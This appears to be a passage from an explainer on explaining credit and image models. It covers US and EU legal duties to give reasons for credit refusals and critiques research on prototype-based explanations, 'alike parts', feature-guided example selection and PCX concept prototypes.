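In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant its principal reasons. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason.

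This requirement rules out the conditional Shapley values for Q, because they attribute part of the result to years at address, which the formula doesn't score. The bank would have to use the independent version. Q's notice could list just "debt" and "income", because a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone. For example, the CFPB says a notice may list "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence".

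The interpretation describes two acceptable ways to select reasons. A lender can list the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who just passed. The choice can change the order of the reasons. Compared with all six customers, Q loses 16 points to debt and 14 to income. Suppose applicants who just pass typically have an income of 6 and a debt of 5, which gives a score of exactly 50. Compared with them, Q loses 21 points to income and 14 to debt. The notice would list both factors either way. But the CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help, so in a model with thirty features, the comparison group could determine which four an applicant sees.

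Both methods also assume that each factor has its own score. The 12-point deduction depends on income and debt together. The interpretation doesn't explain how to divide such a deduction between factors, but it accepts other methods that produce substantially similar results.

The duty to give reasons still applies in December 2026, although the CFPB has withdrawn some of its guidance. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* includes a 2022 circular about notices for credit decisions based on complex algorithms, which it withdrew in May 2025. The regulation itself changed on 21 July 2026, but the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* leave the duty in place. They end the "effects test" for practices that disadvantage a group, narrow the ban on discouraging applicants, and set new conditions for special-purpose credit programmes.

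In the European Union, applicants can ask for more than a list of factors. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the leading case on automated credit assessment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The court added that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. The bank therefore probably couldn't satisfy the court by sending Q its formula, even though the formula is short. The bank could instead tell Q that an income of 6 and a debt of 5 would have been just enough, which Shapley values don't show.

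The European Union's new Consumer Credit Directive goes further. Article 18, *Obligation to assess the creditworthiness of the consumer* (2023), covers assessments that involve automated processing of personal data. Consumers can request a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing. They can also give their own view and ask for a review of the decision. A lender that refuses them credit must tell them that the assessment was automated and how to contest it. Member states must apply these rules from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). Freshfields' *Germany finalises its CCD 2023 implementation* (2026) reported in April that Germany would adopt its law about half a year late but still apply it from that date.

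The EU's AI Act also covers credit scoring. According to Leaseurope, a federation for the leasing industry, systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the obligations for these systems will now take effect on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

A prototype is a poor way to meet any of these duties. Citing customer 4 wouldn't show Q which factors counted or what change would have led to approval, and it would reveal another customer's record.

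### The case for prototypes in tabular data

Karolczak and Stefanowski argue in *Overlooked and Underutilized* (November 2026) that prototypes deserve a much larger role when people want to understand or audit a model. They give a geometric argument and a psychological one.

In the geometric argument, each kind of explanation describes a different aspect of the space of possible cases. Feature importance identifies the axes that matter, counterfactuals locate the decision boundary, and prototypes show which regions real cases occupy, and so whether the model was trained on similar cases. For the loan model, the axes are income and debt. The counterfactual for Q, an income of 6 and a debt of 5, lies on the boundary. No past customer is within 2.24 units of that point, whereas five of the six customers have another customer within 1.41.

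Karolczak and Stefanowski also suggest that people could use prototypical parts as targets. A counterfactual leaves a person close to rejection, so a small change in the bank's rules could undo their effort. Customer 2, with a score of 63, is a safer target but harder to reach, because Q would have to raise income by 4 and cut debt by 4, rather than the 3 and 2 needed for the counterfactual.

The geometric argument shows why people need to know where the data lie, but they can find this out without prototypes. Searching the whole file shows where the data lie in more detail than a few prototypes do, as the example of applicant R (income 5, debt 4) showed.

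The psychological argument for prototypes is that people naturally categorize things by comparing them with typical examples, so a prototype takes less mental effort to understand than a list of weights. Karolczak and Stefanowski borrow Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, analytical thinking. They expect people to grasp a matching prototype quickly, and to notice when one doesn't match and examine that prediction more slowly. They propose screening many predictions with prototypes, then investigating the suspicious ones with feature attributions.

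They offer no new experiment to support this. They cite a study by Jeyakumar and colleagues in which people preferred examples and understood them better for images, text and audio, none of which is tabular data. They also acknowledge that the cognitive benefits remain "largely unproven" in applied, high-stress settings. The expected switch to careful thinking depends on people noticing a mismatch. The small study of radiologists found lower accuracy when prototypes accompanied wrong predictions.

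Karolczak and Stefanowski consider prototypical parts the most promising option because whole rows of a table are slow to read, but no general network can yet learn these parts from tables. Their paper therefore supports developing and testing new methods more than it supports replacing attributions with today's prototypes. They propose measuring "constructive distrust", meaning whether an explanation makes people look more carefully when the model is wrong.

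### Alike parts

One combination is already possible with an ordinary model. "Alike parts", the method that Karolczak and Stefanowski introduced in the paper of that name, uses attributions to pick out the features that matter in a comparison with a prototype:

1. Compute the attributions for the case and for its nearest prototype.
2. Square each attribution and divide it by the sum of the squares for that case or prototype.
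3. Multiply the two results for each feature.
4. Highlight the features whose product is above the mean.

| | Income | Debt | Years at address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q's attributions | −14 | −16 | 0 |
| Q, normalised | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Customer 4's attributions | −14 | −12 | 0 |
| Customer 4, normalised | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Product | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0 |

The mean product is 0.16, so the method shows income and debt and hides the irrelevant match on years at address. The result depends on the attribution method. With conditional Shapley values, only debt would be above the mean.

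"Alike" refers to the importance of a feature, not its value. In one example from the diabetes data, the method highlights glucose even though the patient's reading is 102 and the prototype's is 62. A user could easily misread the highlight as meaning that the two readings are close.

Squaring also discards the direction of an effect. Suppose the bank adds customer 6 as a third prototype. Customer 6 is then the prototype nearest to R. Income adds 2 points to R's score and subtracts 3 from customer 6's, yet income is the only feature the method highlights. Squaring is optional, but without it, the products of the signed attributions are −6 for income, 4 for debt and 0 for years at address. Their mean is −0.67, so the method would highlight years at address, even though the formula ignores it.

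The published example also doesn't match the stated formula. It compares two apples and highlights size, sweetness and ripeness, but applying the formula to the printed attributions leaves out size.

Karolczak and Stefanowski also use the products to choose prototypes. They add them to the cost that the k-medoids method minimises:

cost = Σ over cases, for the nearest prototype, of [distance + β × (sum of the products over all features)]

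Because a lower cost is better, the extra term penalises a prototype if the same features matter for it and for the cases it represents. The aim is a set of prototypes that shows a wider range of important features. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

With Euclidean distance and a β of 2.5, one of the values in the paper, customer 3 replaces customer 2 as the prototype for approvals because this gives a lower objective value (6.84 against 7.14). Customer 4 remains the prototype for refusals. Income contributed more than debt to customer 2's score, but debt contributed more to customer 3's, so the auditor now sees a case in which debt mattered most. However, the prototypes agree with the bank on 36 of the 42 whole-number applicants, down from 39.

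On real data, adding the term raises surrogate fidelity in some cases and lowers it in others. Karolczak and Stefanowski added it to three selection methods for random forests, using attributions from either Tree SHAP or Tree Interpreter, a faster method that also uses the structure of the trees. The table gives the change in agreement with the forest, in percentage points.

| | A-PETE, Tree SHAP | A-PETE, Tree Interpreter | SM-A, Tree SHAP | SM-A, Tree Interpreter | Equal number per class, Tree SHAP | Equal number per class, Tree Interpreter |
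|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple quality | +7.7 | +7.1 | −17.6 | +5.9 | +1.7 | +1.8 |
| Rain in Australia | −3.8 | −1.4 | −0.6 | +0.6 | −2.1 | +0.7 |
| Breast cancer | −3.5 | 0 | −14.9 | −4.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Diabetes | −3.9 | −0.7 | +6.5 | −5.2 | +4.6 | +0.7 |
| Airline passenger satisfaction | 0 | −2.9 | −8.6 | −8.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Wine quality | +2.6 | +0.9 | +1.7 | −4.5 | +6.9 | +3.1 |

Karolczak and Stefanowski report a "positive trend" towards higher fidelity (p ≈ 0.068). If we take the better of the two attribution methods each time, fidelity is higher with the new term in ten of the 18 comparisons, lower in four and tied in four. But this gives the new version two chances to score higher than the old one. With Tree SHAP alone, fidelity is higher in seven comparisons and lower in eight, and with Tree Interpreter alone, it is higher in eight and lower in seven. More varied prototypes therefore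 need not reduce fidelity, but the results don't show a reliable improvement. The term worked best with the simple rule that selects an equal number of prototypes per class.

Karolczak and Stefanowski intend the method mainly to help people understand predictions, with fidelity a secondary goal, and they leave it to future work to test whether the method does this.

### Choosing examples by their important features

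Another combination uses attributions to choose the examples but doesn't show the attributions to the user. This avoids adding a second explanation to the display, which did not improve reliance in the bird study. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, developed such a method for images:

1. Use LIME to find the most important regions of each training image.
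2. For each class, keep the regions that recur across 1,000 images.
3. Use SAGE to discard those that contribute little to the model's confidence.
4. Group similar regions and keep one from each group.
5. Build an average-looking image for the class from the median value of each pixel.
6. Rank the training images of the predicted class by how closely they match this median image in the important regions, and show the top three.

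The method favours typical examples over close ones. For R, an ordinary search puts customer 6 first, but this method would put customer 4 first, because customer 4 has the same income (3) and debt (6) as the median refused customer. Showing typical examples should make errors easier to notice, because a wrongly classified case will look out of place among them.

Ford and Keane tested this on handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script that the participants were not expected to know. They randomly assigned 98 people to see either ordinary nearest neighbours or the new selection. Each person judged 36 classifications, half of them wrong.

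| | Ordinary neighbours | Feature-guided selection |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of wrong classifications (1 to 5, lower is better) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rating of right classifications (1 to 5, higher is better) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Share of judgements that were correct | 65% | 70% |
| Seconds per image | 15.7 | 12.9 |

Participants became more critical of wrong classifications but not of right ones. They didn't find the new examples more helpful, and their trust in the system did not change significantly. This is good for appropriate reliance because they detected more errors without feeling more confident in the model.

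It is less clear that the attributions caused the improvement. The published ranking formula compares training images with the median image, not with the image being explained. If applied to a whole class, it would select the same three images every time the model predicted that class. Those images would then be closer to prototypes than to neighbours. Testing a third group with images chosen for their closeness to the median, without weighting by importance, would have shown how much the attributions added.

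The study therefore offers some of the best evidence so far that typical examples can help people find errors, but the evidence comes from only one set of clean, centred digits. A person can compare three digits at a glance, while three examples chosen the same way from a loan file would be rows of numbers, which are harder to compare.

### Prototypes made of reasons

A prototype can also represent a typical set of reasons instead of a typical case. In the loan model, the approved applicant with an income of 8 and a debt of 7 had attributions of +19 for income and −12 for debt. The averages for the three approved customers are +12 for income and +8.7 for debt, and debt counts in favour of all three. The comparison shows that the bank approved this applicant for unusual reasons.

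Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, apply this idea to image networks. Their method, prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), attributes each prediction to concepts rather than pixels. Concepts are patterns that individual units inside the network respond to, such as feathers or water. Each prediction then has a list of numbers, one per concept.

For each class, PCX fits a Gaussian mixture to these lists, describing them as several clusters, each with a centre and a spread. The centres are the prototypes, and the user sees the training image closest to each one. For a new prediction, the likelihood under the mixture shows how unusual its reasons are, and the difference from the nearest centre shows which concepts counted more or less than usual. In one example, the model relied more on water and less on the colour red for a flamingo picture than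 it did for the prototype.

Dreyer and colleagues tested whether attributions improve the prototypes. They built one set from attributions and another from the units' raw activity, then used each to detect animals from other, related classes. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen outlier gets a more unusual score than a randomly chosen ordinary case. Guessing would give 50%. On three networks, prototypes built from attributions with their preferred method scored 71% to 83%, compared with 54% to 61% for those built from raw activity.

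Detecting pictures from unrelated collections is easier. On networks trained to recognise birds, PCX averaged 98.0%, compared with 92.0% for a method based on the network's probabilities and 87.4% for Energy, a standard detector. Energy's average was low mainly because it failed on one of the three networks. Energy did slightly better than PCX on two other datasets.

PCX also exposed spurious signals. The most important concept in the prototype for "carton" was a Chinese watermark. A separate cluster of unusual predictions contained cats sitting in cartons, and the network was using the cats as evidence for a carton. In another case, PCX failed to flag an unrelated blurry picture as unusual. The concepts revealed that the network had learned to associate blur with a type of necktie, because many training pictures of that tie were blurry.

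These examples show the danger of treating a typical prediction as a sound one. The watermark was part of the network's usual reasoning about cartons, so PCX could score a new picture with the watermark as typical. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that PCX can validate new predictions automatically once someone has examined the prototypes, but this works only if that person recognises every spurious concept in them. PCX also needs many cases per class, far more than the bank's six customers, because its estimates of each cluster's spread are unstable when there are few.
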